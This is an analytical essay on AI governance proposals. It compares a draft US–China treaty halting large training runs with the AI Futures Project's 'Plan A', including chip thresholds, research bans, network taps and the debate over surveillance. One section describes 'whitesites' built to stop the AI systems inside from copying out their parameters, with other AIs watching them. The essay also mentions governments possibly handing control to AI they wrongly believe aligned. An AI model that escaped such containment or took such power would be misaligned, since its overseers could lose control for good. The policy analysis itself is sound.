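The United States and China would run the agreement through an Executive Council, and a technical body would do the daily work. Other countries could join, but they would get a seat on the council only if it expanded.

| Subject | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| New models | No training above 10^24 FLOP |
| Existing models | No further training above 10^23 FLOP |
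| Smaller training runs | Above 10^22 FLOP, inspectors see the code and data and must approve the run |
| Chip clusters | Anything above 16 H100-equivalents, or with more memory than 16 H100s (1,280 gigabytes), goes into a declared, monitored facility |
| Registers | Governments list these chips within 120 days and update the list every 90 days |
| Moving chips | 14 days' notice, and approval from the technical body |
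| Surprise inspections | Access within 24 hours, at most 20 times a year in any one country |
| Leaving | 12 months' notice, and the country gives up its large clusters and chipmaking equipment |

The cap on new models is a hundredth of the threshold at which the 2023 US order required only a report. Several open-weight models already exceed the cap, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. People could keep using these models, and the technical body could allow larger runs for purposes such as medicine or self-driving cars.

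The draft's definition of superintelligence makes the cap much harsher. Officials would assume that anyone who broke the training limits without permission was trying to create superintelligence, which the draft defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They would assume the same of a drug company that trained an unapproved protein model with 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

### Whom the thresholds reach

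The rule applies only to more than 16 H100s. Sixteen cost about $500,000 in 2025. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of the agreement that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that this limit is twice the one the book called clearly safe. Scher and colleagues say the limit might have to fall to eight.

| Owner | Hardware | Rough price | Covered? |
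|---|---|---|---|
| Gamer | One high-end graphics card | $2,000 | No |
| University laboratory | Two servers with eight H100s each | $500,000 | No, but exactly at the limit |
| The same laboratory with a third server | 24 H100s | $750,000 | Yes |
| Start-up | 64 H100s | $2 million | Yes, and the chips move to a monitored site, where the start-up can use them remotely |
| Cloud company | 10,000 H100s | $310 million | Yes, though the chips can usually stay where they are |

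The limit covers more people than the table suggests, because chips in the same building count together. Three laboratories that share a building and own one H100 server each would be over the limit. A single server with eight of Nvidia's newer B200 chips would also be over it, because each B200 is more than twice as fast as an H100.

Even gaming computers could count toward the limit. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) puts an H100 at 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer PC hardware, so roughly 50 to 160 gaming PCs in one building would exceed it. Scher and colleagues chose not to rely on a distinction between AI chips and other chips, and would monitor any cluster above the threshold that could be set up for AI. On that reading, a large gaming café or an animation studio would have to register. An annex could exempt them, but it has not been written yet.

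The training rules also apply to people who own no chips. Scher and colleagues assume that an H100 does about 10^15 useful operations a second, 2.5 times the speed assumed earlier. At that speed, a training run of 10^22 FLOP takes about 2,800 chip-hours, which would cost about $7,000 at a rental price of $2.50 an hour. An American graduate student using a grant of that size for a training run would need written approval from an American inspector and a Chinese one. The student would also have to let the technical body's staff inspect the training data, and could use only methods on an approved list.

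Some early readers thought the cluster limit was too strict. One calculated that 16 H100s would need almost 2,000 years to match the largest training run of the time, and suggested allowing 64. But Scher and colleagues set the limit to prevent much smaller runs. Sixteen H100s would take two years to reach the proposed training cap of 10^24 FLOP, and 64 would take only six months.

A low limit also changes how officials have to search. They can find 10,000 chips using satellite images and electricity records, but these are almost useless for finding 16. Scher and colleagues would rely on sales records, payments to owners who come forward, sting operations and informers. They expect it to take two years to find the clusters between 16 and 100 chips, although their draft treaty gives governments 120 days. Most of the work of investigating people rather than buildings would therefore go into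 finding clusters about the size of a university laboratory's.

### Limits on what people may study and publish

The draft restricts research because better algorithms would otherwise make the chip limits useless. Even at the slowest rate of progress mentioned earlier, where the computing power needed for the same result falls by two-thirds each year, about five H100s could do next year what 16 can do today, and a good gaming PC could do it in about four years. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, equalled about two years of ordinary progress.

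Governments would then have to monitor home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt this is possible and say it is "certainly not morally desirable". They would rather restrict a few thousand or tens of thousands of researchers than watch everyone who owns a computer.

The treaty would restrict research on better ways to train general-purpose AI, training spread over many sites, and the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Officials would classify each topic as either controlled, meaning they would monitor the work, or prohibited. Governments would have to stop all prohibited research in their territory, and funding, teaching or publishing it would also be forbidden. Work on particular applications, such as diagnosing diseases or modelling the climate, would stay legal.

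The treaty's research ban restricts speech, which a limit on chips does not. The ban also has no clear boundary. While chips can be counted, there is no way to measure whether an idea would "materially advance" the world towards superintelligence. A panel of government representatives would decide, and could change its mind after a researcher had started work. A co-author acknowledged in an online discussion that the team did not have good answers about the details.

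Researchers also can't hand over what they know as they could a server, so officials would have to monitor them personally. The draft includes interviews like those Barnett suggested, but American and Chinese officials would conduct them and could also interview people in neighbouring fields. Officials could track where these people worked, and auditors from both countries might be based in some organisations. Each government would set penalties harsh enough to deter violations. Sastry and colleagues had considered researchers a poor target for governance partly out of concern for privacy and freedom of thought.

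American courts have never settled whether such a ban would be constitutional. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never ruled on whether that rule violates the First Amendment. AI research would be harder to restrict, because so many people work in the field and so much of the research is already public.

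### Countries that refuse

Members would normally refuse to sell AI chips to a country that stayed out of the treaty. They would also need permission to sell it any other chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better, which includes the processors in phones and laptops. The pressure could therefore affect people who have nothing to do with AI.

If there were credible evidence that a country was trying to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Abecassis describes the members as a defensive military coalition. They would have to keep any action proportionate, explain it publicly and stop once the threat was over.

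Miotti (2026) argues in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. But a government that thinks the danger is exaggerated may well want to build it, and such a government would not have agreed to the draft's definitions. At the rental price used above, a training run at the 10^24 cap costs about $700,000. Under the draft, members could treat a slightly larger run as an attempt to build superintelligence.

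### Two governments in charge

The council acts only by consensus, which protects the United States and China from each other, since neither can impose a new rule and each can veto the technical body's decisions. But each could also block a surprise inspection of its own territory, or a finding that it had used force improperly.

Everyone else has less protection under the newer draft. The council could amend the agreement for all members, while other governments could only make recommendations and attend a conference every three years. The earlier draft gave each country a vote in a general conference, set up a council of 15 members, and required the agency to keep approved training runs confidential. The newer draft would send everything the technical body learns to Washington and Beijing, because Scher and colleagues think both will insist on checking compliance for themselves.

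The proposed treaty would protect whistle-blowers who report violations of the treaty or activities that risk human extinction. The protection covers employees, contractors, officials and their families, cancels any agreement that would silence them, and offers them asylum. It would probably not cover an official who revealed that the government was using researcher interviews to harass its opponents. If the United States or China punished a whistle-blower, the council could find that country in violation only if that country consented.

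Of the three versions of the objection, capture is therefore the strongest against this draft. Two governments would decide who may train a model and what researchers may publish, and they might also hold a remote switch for the chips, one of the methods the draft allows. A researcher could ask officials to clarify or move the boundary of the ban, but the draft provides no independent appeal. American courts might step in, though Chinese courts would be much less likely to. Because the Chinese government already has most of these powers over its own citizens, the treaty would add more to an American president's power than to the Chinese government's.

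The treaty would intrude severely on AI researchers and anyone training a medium-sized model, but most people could keep using existing chatbots without an inspector reading their conversations. That depends on existing models being safe to run. Scher and colleagues say that once a model could cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments would also have to control inference, using more invasive measures. In August 2025 they thought that existing models did not obviously pose this problem, but companies have since released far more capable ones.

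The draft also makes it easy to expand the controls in an emergency. The head of the technical body could immediately lower the thresholds or widen the research ban for 30 days, unless the United States or China vetoed the change. Both countries would have to approve keeping the stricter rule for longer. If the research ban worked, it would at least reduce the pressure to extend the rules to home computers.

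### How Scher and colleagues answer the fear

Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse the treaty's central data centres, its monitoring of AI training and its tracking of researchers, but argue that the current course carries a far greater risk of authoritarian rule. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, perhaps one to ten people would control the world's most powerful technology, and it might never be possible to remove them.

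A halt would prevent this, so it answers thedavidsj's fear of a permanent dictatorship as long as the United States and China obey their own ban. The reply does less to address ordinary repression, which needs no superintelligence. It also compares the treaty with an uncontrolled race, though critics might prefer a milder policy to both. Supporters of one such policy, Plan A, which would slow AI development under supervision, shared the worry that a research ban would hold back safety research and added that such agreements often broke down in their war games. If the treaty collapsed, governments might keep the lists of researchers and the new police powers.

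Scher and colleagues point out that the US government already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear plants and restricts the publication of nuclear research. Scher is more careful about such precedents in the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, saying that states have done similar things "to some extent" but that the proposal is not a normal one. The report by Scher and colleagues suggests three safeguards, which are sharing control among countries, defining powers narrowly and being transparent. It says that such safeguards "likely" exist for domestic law, but the draft treaty requires few of them.

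### Does the case need a 10 per cent risk of extinction?

MIRI considers catastrophe the most likely result of building superintelligence with present methods. Scher and colleagues base their public case on a lower probability, arguing that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify the agreement. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10 per cent or more if AI came to outperform humans at every task, while the majority put it lower.

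The exact risk of extinction matters less than how it compares with the danger of the treaty itself. Suppose the halt would halve the risk of extinction, and a permanent dictatorship would be as bad as extinction. If the extinction risk is 10 per cent, the halt is worth having as long as it adds less than 5 percentage points to the risk of such a dictatorship, ignoring its other drawbacks. If the extinction risk is 1 per cent, the limit is half a percentage point. A 1 per cent risk to eight billion people still means 80 million expected deaths, which could justify a great deal of inconvenience and expense. But at that level, even a small underestimate of the risk of dictatorship could mean that the treaty does more harm than good.

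If Scher and colleagues are right that the halt makes dictatorship less likely, they don't need an estimate of extinction risk, because preventing extinction and preventing dictatorship would not conflict. Their argument about dictatorship depends on superintelligence obeying its owners, while the argument about extinction depends on it disobeying them. Both can support a halt, since nobody knows which kind a company would build. But both also depend on someone being able to build superintelligence fairly soon. A person who doubts this might still accept a register of large clusters, which would help catch smugglers, but would have little reason to accept a ban on publishing research.

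## What the 2026 proposal "Plan A" would require of chip owners

Plan A would let the largest training runs continue under a limit that the United States and China raise together, whereas Scher and colleagues want to halt those runs, possibly for decades. Plan A would also let the world build far more chips than it has now. The plan comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. The group announced it in *AI 2040* in July 2026, calling it a recommendation and not a prediction.

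The plan is written as a year-by-year story running to 2040, with more than a dozen supplements on the details. Scott Alexander, who wrote a little of the plan but is not a co-author, explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the American government in the story makes only good choices, while other governments behave as the group expects they really would, including by cheating. Superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The story's figures for the 2030s therefore depend on a long run of good American decisions.

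### From the factory to the "whitesite"

The controls would start with the factories, since only a few can make advanced AI chips. Each would have to register with its government, admit inspectors and sell only to licensed buyers. A buyer such as Google would also have to register and accept inspections, and would need permission to resell chips. Auditors from both countries would check where new chips went.

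Governments would then look for the chips already in use. Most are in giant data centres, and investigators could trace others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. Roughly 20 million AI chips had been shipped by late 2025, so the missing 1.5 per cent would be about 300,000.

That is a large number of chips to leave unaccounted for, given that the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would send investigators after 17 H100s in one building. Plan A can tolerate it because the declared projects would keep advancing. *Introducing Plan A* estimates that a secret project using the missing chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. A passage of the scenario that a reader quoted to the AI Futures Project puts the chance that such a project stays hidden and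 moves fast enough at less than 10 per cent. If these estimates are right, governments would not need the informers and sting operations that the treaty relies on to find small clusters.

Each country would move the chips it had found to licensed data centres, called "whitesites", which the other country's auditors could inspect. The list of rules in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* has no exemption for small owners, so a university with a single H100 server might have to give it up and use it remotely.

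Whoever ran a whitesite would have to protect it against hackers and against the AI systems inside. Its connection to the outside would be so slow that copying a model's parameters out would take decades, and guards would search people for USB drives. AI systems from other companies and countries would watch the site's own systems and report anything suspicious to human monitors.

Auditors would use network taps on each data centre's cables to check what the chips were doing. Inspectors receive only hashes in the designs described in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* and by Cankaya and colleagues. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review of the plan, instead describes taps that would give governments physical access to the plain text.

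Alexander expects the verification technology to take one or two years to develop. In an 80,000 Hours Podcast interview (Rodriguez and Cox 2026), Kokotajlo's side estimated that the initial hardware would cost less than $10 billion. The hardware would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. The cost would therefore be a minor burden for owners compared with losing the right to decide where their chips go, who may buy them and who may come in to inspect them.

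### Switches in the other country's hands

Each government would also be able to stop the other's chips. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a broadly sympathetic critique of the plan, the United States would put nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and their chips would run only while China kept sending encrypted "continue" messages. China would put its data centres in Canada on the same terms. If either country broke the deal, the other would stop the messages and destroy the buildings.

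"Plan A" calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine. It would also cover chip factories and robots, which each country would keep in special zones that the other could easily destroy. The plan would rely on cruder off-switches until the cryptographic ones were ready.

"Plan A" treats such an extreme measure as necessary because the plan would let the world build so much computing power. Its aim is to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and progress keeps accelerating. The plan would hold back software from about 2030, but the world's stock of computing power would grow about fivefold a year until 2033 and more slowly afterwards. Forethought calculates that the stock would reach about 100 times its 2030 level by 2033 and 10,000 times by 2040.

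The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much compute makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. Suppose an explosion starting in 2030 would have taken a year. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion starting then would be 25 times as fast and take about two weeks. If the deal collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times as fast and take less than a day. Governments would have almost no time to react, so a failed deal could leave the world in more danger than no deal.

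Kokotajlo's answer is to destroy the data centres built since the deal, so that a new race would start from roughly the old level. Each country would also keep chips in cold storage, in proportion to what it owned before the deal and out of the other's reach. While the deal lasted, the United States would give up much of its lead. Forethought reports that by 2040 the United States would have 35 per cent of the world's compute, China 20 per cent and other countries 45 per cent. After the mutual destruction of data centres, the United States would own 80 per cent of the remaining compute and China 8 per cent.

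The foreign switch could deter a president from secretly using the country's data centres to train an AI for seizing power, because China might shut them all down in response. Courts and inspectors cannot threaten anything comparable. But China would have no reason to use the switch if the president used permitted AI to spy on Americans, and it might threaten a shutdown to win an unrelated dispute.

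The switch also deters cheating only if a government would use it. Forethought thinks China might hesitate, because the United States would destroy China's data centres in return, and most of both countries' industry might also be destroyed. It leans towards a different order, in which governments first ban new data centres and chip factories and let AI improve slowly through better software. Companies would then own fewer chips, but a breakdown would be less explosive.

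### What developers would have to publish

Kokotajlo calls another principle of the plan "total research transparency". AI companies would publish nearly everything about how they train their models and what happens in their research clusters. Any data centre that trained AI would have to enter basic facts, such as the size of its training runs, in a public database and prove that it was running the code it claimed to run. Conversations with customers would stay private, and companies could keep the finished model's parameters private too.

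Kokotajlo wants outsiders to be able to spot unsafe methods and to see exactly what values a company puts into its models. That would make it harder for a company or a president to build AI systems with a secret loyalty. Publication would also help smaller companies catch up.

Plan A's approach to research is nearly the opposite of the publishing ban that Scher and colleagues propose. When a reader asked the AI Futures Project for such restrictions, one of the plan's co-authors replied that limits on speech would probably make the public worse at judging AI's risks. He was still open to them if governments were willing to impose them and someone found a way to reduce the harm, so the plan's tolerance of open research is a preference rather than a fixed principle.

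Under Plan A, American and Chinese regulators would ban training methods they considered too dangerous, though researchers could still publish them. All companies would face the same limit on how capable their models could be. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says that all the evidence behind a ban would be public, so that anyone could check the regulators' reasoning.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* quotes an example from the scenario. In 2031, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning while it works. Such AI would be worth a lot of money, but safety testers could no longer rely on examining a model before its release. Chinese regulators want to allow it and American regulators want to ban it. The US president calls Xi Jinping, they bargain and threaten each other, and Xi agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

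The company has no part in that decision and no international court to appeal to. In the scenario, methods get banned when most countries, weighted by bargaining power, consider them unsafe. Kokotajlo replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose and would accept a better procedure if someone proposed one. One appendix suggests that courts could step in when a regulator does a bad job. That would help an American company more than a Chinese one, and publicity alone would not force either government to change its mind.

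### Rules for chatbots, phones and laptops

Most people would notice the plan through the AI services they use. From about 2030, the United States and China would stop companies from training new open-weight models. Nobody would search computers for existing ones, so people could keep running old models at home. But new models would run only in monitored data centres, and users would have to trust the data centres' operators.

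Plan A treats open-weight models as too dangerous because a developer cannot add safeguards once people have their own copies. It proposes open algorithms instead. Any company with enough compute could use the published research to build a comparable model, so no single company or government could decide what AI the whole world may use. This would do more to protect competition between companies than to protect people who want to ask an AI a question without any company seeing it.

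For those users, the plan relies on zero data retention. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* reports that the plan would cap how much compute could run worldwide under each level of protection.

| What happens to users' data | Cap in H100-equivalents | Share of the total if all caps are full |
|---|---|---|
| Providers store nothing | 100,000 | 0.0001% |
| "Probabilistic" zero retention, which presumably means that providers keep a random sample | 100 million | 0.1% |
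| No promise of zero retention | 100 billion | 99.9% |

The full promise would cover only a few relatively weak AI systems. Its cap is about an eighth of the computing power of Meta's Prometheus site in May 2026.

The shares in the table exaggerate the loss to an ordinary user, because most of the 100 billion would probably do industrial work and research. If chips handled chatbot requests at the same rate as in the data centre imagined earlier, where 10,000 chips answer ten million a day, the caps would let the top level answer roughly 100 million requests a day, or one for every 80 people in the world. The middle level could answer about 12 a day for each person. The real numbers could be much higher, since small models need less compute per answer, but many everyday conversations would probably have only the weaker protection.

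Plan A may not need the limits that affect users' privacy most. Kokotajlo told the critic that the plan would "still work OK" without the ban on open-weight models and with much more zero retention.

At first, the rules would not cover phones and laptops. Plan A estimates that training one frontier model would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world today, linked together. A government might be able to do this, but not in secret. So far, the largest successful training run spread over distant sites has reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale, and it used AI chips.

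*AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes two measures to consider if the output of consumer hardware seemed likely to reach about twice its current level. Governments could cap the number of ordinary chips and make manufacturers trade permits for them, or manufacturers could redesign the chips so that they were useless for training AI. The paper predicts that buyers would at worst face a tax, which the redesign would avoid, and would not need a licence.

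Sastry and colleagues advised governments not to extend their rules to consumer hardware, whereas Plan A specifies in advance when it might do so. Alexander estimates that consumer hardware would reach twice its current level in the mid-2030s at ordinary rates of growth, and the scenario's economic boom would make that happen sooner. The decision would therefore probably arise while the plan was still in force. Either measure would apply to manufacturers, so officials would not need to inspect anyone's laptop. However, people would eventually be unable to buy a new computer that could train AI unless they paid extra for an old design.

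The estimate of 5 to 10 per cent also applies only to a frontier model, and older but still dangerous models will need much less hardware as methods improve. Alexander accepts that a deal of this kind becomes impossible once academic equipment is enough, and that stopping the improvement in methods completely could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions". Partly for this reason, "Plan A" aims to finish within a decade or two. But if researchers have not learned by then how to make superintelligence safe, the plan allows the pause to continue indefinitely. Governments would then face pressure to expand the controls, which the schedule was meant to avoid.

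### How the authors would spread power

Kokotajlo's group wants many companies to reach the frontier together. If progress is slow and the research is public, companies that are behind can catch up. Countries that join the deal would receive data centres and a share of the compute. Plan A predicts that in 2035 about ten AI companies, spread over three to six countries, will each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute.

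Under Plan A, each country would regulate its own companies and the other countries would verify what it was doing, without a world regulator. Plan A does not propose nationalising the companies. It argues that network taps would also spread power, because the American government can already look inside domestic data centres if it wants to, and the taps would let foreign governments and the public see how the companies train their models as well.

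Having ten companies in several countries would make it harder for a government to control all AI by taking over one of them. But each company would still need a licence from its own government, and both superpowers would have to tolerate its methods. Competition would protect a customer in Europe who could switch to a provider in another country, but it would do less for someone in China whose government blocked foreign providers.

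Plan A would also have governments sell permits for computing power and use the proceeds to pay a "citizen's dividend". The dividend would start at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reach $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. By 2036 or 2037, only 8 per cent of Americans would have paid work. Most people would be rich, but they would live on money from the system that licensed the chips, and a government that wanted to punish its opponents could threaten to stop their payments. The same danger would exist under any plan in which AI took most jobs and the state supported people without work.

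In the story, governments become convinced in 2040 that their AI systems are fully aligned and give them the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons, while people continue to decide ordinary policy. The AI systems could then block a coup. But if the governments were wrong about the systems' alignment, people might never be able to take that power back.

The authors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something similar at 5 to 20 per cent. Even if governments did, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe. *Introducing Plan A* says the biggest risk of going too slowly is that the deal collapses, but gives no probability for it. Alexander mentions the nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow, which lasted for decades, and the nuclear deal with Iran, which he says barely lasted two years.

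### Sabotage, a spent lead, a race or a shutdown

The proposal compares Plan A with four other courses, which Zvi Mowshowitz summarises in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*. In Plan B, the United States sabotages Chinese AI projects to gain time. In Plan C, the leading developers "burn the lead", slowing down for safety only as far as their head start allows. Plan D is a race to superintelligence, which Mowshowitz says is still mostly the path the world is on. Plan S, for "shut it all down", resembles the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted.

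Kokotajlo argues that plans B, C and D would make surveillance and abuse of power more likely than Plan A, because fewer companies and countries would have frontier AI and the public would know much less about how they trained it. Alexander says a race might end with one company pulling ahead and collecting much of the income that workers now earn. Its government would then become its partner or seize it, unless the company overthrew the government first. In each case a small group would control the strongest AI, and other people would have little say in what it does.

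This argument, like Scher and colleagues' case for their treaty, depends on AI becoming extremely powerful fairly soon. If AI develops more slowly, a race could leave several ordinary companies competing for customers, and Plan A would have given two governments extraordinary power over them for little benefit.

Kokotajlo concedes that there is a serious case that Plan S would involve less surveillance than Plan A. A world without new frontier models would have less AI to monitor or abuse, although the treaty's rules for researchers show that enforcing a shutdown can be intrusive in other ways. The group recommends against Plan S because it doubts that governments would agree to the plan or keep to it for long. Still, one co-author wrote in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement that Plan S "might even be better than Plan A".

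The group began to revise its advice almost immediately. Lawfare's podcast *Scaling Laws* invited Kokotajlo to explain why he had changed his estimate of how likely governments were to adopt the plan. He told Rodriguez and Cox, in an interview recorded in late July 2026, that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match its rules. He argued that slowing American developers would slow Chinese ones as well, because the Chinese mostly build on American progress. For the near term he suggested chip tracking, protection for whistle-blowers, and a rule that companies use, for example, 80 per cent of their compute to serve customers and only 20 per cent for research.

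These steps are much milder than whitesites and foreign off-switches, and Congress could pass them without waiting for China. But taking them first would postpone one of the plan's strongest safeguards, because until China joined, no foreign auditor could check how the US government used its new powers over American AI companies.

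## The dispute over whether Plan A is a surveillance state

Soon after Plan A appeared in July 2026, people began calling it an "Orwellian dystopia" and a "global panopticon". Scott Alexander replied in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* that they had mistaken ordinary industrial regulation for tyranny. The strongest case against him is *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a LessWrong post that predicts the plan will let governments read almost everything people do with AI.

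Alexander writes mainly about chipmakers and data centres, which would have to register and admit inspectors, while the critic writes mainly about the conversations that pass through those data centres. Each therefore leaves much of the other's argument unanswered.

### Paperwork for chipmakers

Alexander separates the direct drawbacks of a regulation from the indirect ones. The direct drawback of a cocaine ban is that people who enjoy cocaine can't get it. The indirect drawbacks come from enforcement, and he lists no-knock raids, stop-and-frisk searches, sniffer dogs at airports and the rise of the Mexican cartels. People who fear a police state are worried about the indirect drawbacks.

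He guesses that Plan A's chip rules would directly raise the price of AI chips by a few per cent. By his figures, the price of a given amount of computing falls by 30 per cent a year, so a 5 per cent increase would disappear in about seven weeks. (The plan's limits on how capable AI may become would cost far more, since they would also delay whatever good a superintelligence might do. He leaves them aside because he is answering a complaint about surveillance.)

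As for indirect effects, he sees no reason why paperwork for chip factories should damage liberty more than paperwork for other factories does. He estimates that the rules would move the AI chip industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries to about the 95th in how annoying its regulations are. A footnote gives the three guesses behind this estimate. His own was from the 40th to the 75th, a chip expert's was from the 20th to the 95th, and the AI model Claude Fable's was from the 60th to the 97th. The guesses differ widely on how regulated the industry already is, and none comes with a list of industries for comparison.

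Even an accurate percentile would not settle the argument, because it measures the burden on companies rather than the loss of privacy. Government inspectors watch American slaughterhouses at work, which is probably among the most burdensome kinds of regulation, yet customers lose no privacy. A phone company that secretly sent the police a copy of every call might spend very little doing so.

### Xanax or cocaine?

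Alexander's main comparison is with legal but controlled drugs such as the sedative Xanax. The factories that make Xanax and the pharmacies that sell it must register with the government and accept inspections, and pharmacies must also guard against theft. A month's supply still costs $14. Alexander, a psychiatrist, complains about the forms, the missed prescriptions and the occasional crippling shortages, but he doesn't think the rules have made America a panopticon.

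Controls on Xanax and cocaine turned out so differently largely because of how people get each drug. Most patients who need Xanax can buy it legally, and manufacturers that break the rules can lose their licences. Cocaine users have almost no legal supply. The growers and laboratories are mostly beyond the reach of American inspectors, and a buyer can hide a gram in a pocket, so the police search people and homes.

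AI chips are more like Xanax in this respect. Nobody can make an H100 in a secret laboratory, and Plan A would let licensed companies keep buying chips in enormous numbers. Where governments have blocked the legal supply, smuggling has followed, including hundreds of thousands of chips smuggled into China. An H100 card weighs little more than a kilogram and is worth roughly as much as a kilogram of cocaine at wholesale prices. But training a frontier model takes thousands of these cards in one place and the electricity to run them, so police looking for an illegal project would search warehouses and power records before searching individuals.

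A finished AI model is more like cocaine. It can fit on a portable drive, and unlike cocaine it costs almost nothing to copy. If a government made it a crime to possess certain models, officials would have to search private computers to enforce the law. Plan A avoids this by banning only the training of new open-weight models and leaving existing copies alone. The comparison with Xanax holds as long as governments stick to that policy and dangerous training still needs a large number of chips.

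Xanax is also a less comforting example than Alexander suggests. He mentions in passing that pharmacies must enter each sale in a database open to every doctor in the state. The US Drug Enforcement Administration demanded patients' records from Oregon's database without a court order, although Oregon law required one. Oregon sued, and in 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that federal law overrode the state's requirement. Alexander offers this kind of system as harmless, but officials have used its safety records to investigate people, even if that is a long way from dystopia.

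Apart from smuggling, any comparison with a physical product misses that a data centre handles what its users write, whereas an inspector at a Xanax factory sees pills.

### Banks and chatbots already watch

Alexander replies that people already accept more surveillance than his opponents seem to notice. His bank has a record of where he bought a $9.99 sandwich and would alert the government if the seller were Iranian. The January 2026 export rule introduced checks on chip customers and met little protest.

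His most troubling example concerns chatbots. In February 2026 a mass shooter killed eight people in Canada. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account months earlier for posts about gun violence, and about a dozen employees had reportedly debated whether to tell the authorities. Managers decided the posts did not show a credible or imminent plan. After the shooting, Canada's AI minister summoned the company to discuss when it should go to the police.

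AI also makes other records more useful to governments. Ball (2026), in *We’re sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, writes that US agencies can legally buy bulk data that links an anonymous social media account to a real name and perhaps a home address. He imagines the FBI using hundreds of AI-run accounts to infiltrate the chat groups where people organise protests.

These examples are good evidence against the claim that surveillance would begin with Plan A, but they don't show that more of it would be harmless. One reader of Alexander's essay replied that the existing surveillance is bad too. The Canadian case gives the critic some support, since a government began to press a company about what it should report once the company could read its users' conversations.

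Alexander says that only Plan A would end this monitoring, because it calls for zero data retention in consumer AI. But under the caps described earlier, only a few relatively weak systems could fully offer zero retention. Plan A would make some conversations more private without making private AI the norm.

### Taps on the cables

The critic starts from the plan's own forecast that AI will run most of the economy. People will use it to manage businesses, design products and plan election campaigns. Nearly all of this work will happen in monitored data centres, because there will be no new open-weight models to run elsewhere. Optical taps on the cables will give governments physical access to the traffic as plain text. Reading almost anything that matters will then be technically trivial for a government, which the critic compares to giving officials access to every file on everyone's computer.

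An optical tap splits the light in a fibre so that a second cable carries a copy of the signal. What the government learns depends on the equipment at the end of that cable and on whether the traffic is encrypted when it gets there. In the design by Cankaya and colleagues described earlier, the equipment turns the messages into hashes before anything reaches the inspector. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes a system with a similar aim. Inspectors would receive only information that both sides had agreed to disclose, and confidential data would never leave the building, even in encrypted form. The system could in principle use parts already on sale, but it is still only a design, and its success would also depend on guards and access controls.

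In theory, a government can check data centres without reading users' messages, so the critic is too quick to assume that one requires the other. But privacy would depend on which equipment governments chose and whether they later replaced it.

The cheapest place to install a tap is on the links between a data centre and the outside world, but these are also the most sensitive because they carry users' questions and the model's answers. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that tapping them would cost less than 0.01 per cent of the site's upfront price, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. Chips that train a model together exchange their data inside the building, and that traffic is harder to tap because there is so much more of it.

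Rivalry between the two governments would protect users from foreign spying. American officials would be very unlikely to let Chinese auditors read what American companies and politicians ask their AI systems, and Chinese officials would feel the same about American auditors. Both governments would therefore insist that the other side's inspectors see only hashes. But neither has the same reason to keep its own agencies from reading domestic traffic.

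The United States has tapped cables in this way before. In 2006 Mark Klein, a retired AT&T technician, revealed that the company had installed splitters in San Francisco that copied internet traffic to a room controlled by the National Security Agency.

Some readers of the critique objected that the US government can already obtain conversations with commercial chatbots if it is determined to. Another replied that it normally has to ask a company for stored records and give a reason. An official could lie about the reason, but the company would at least know about the request and could challenge it in court. A direct government connection to the cable would remove the need to ask. Whether Plan A would be worse for an American user therefore depends a good deal on who operates the taps.

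### A promise that governments can drop

Zero data retention is Plan A's main protection for users, and the critic thinks governments would abandon it. The plan describes in detail how to keep the United States and China in the deal, using the threat that each could destroy the other's data centres, but it has no comparable way to hold either country to zero retention. The critic concludes that the planners are relying on hope to protect privacy.

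The critic traces this to a wider problem, which is that Plan A leaves disputes over AI to bargaining between governments, in which ordinary users have no part. Members of the World Trade Organization, by contrast, agree in advance on how to settle disputes, so that the stronger country doesn't simply get its way.

Confidential computing, described earlier, could make the promise somewhat firmer by letting a data centre prove that its software does not save conversations. This would help against a dishonest company, but much less against a government that could order the company to run different software.

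The AI Futures Project author who answered the critic accepted that the two governments might start with Plan A and later switch to a more authoritarian version. He asked whether that was also an argument against every other plan, since he expects a race or a campaign of sabotage to bring more surveillance. He was also willing to drop the open-weight ban and extend zero retention.

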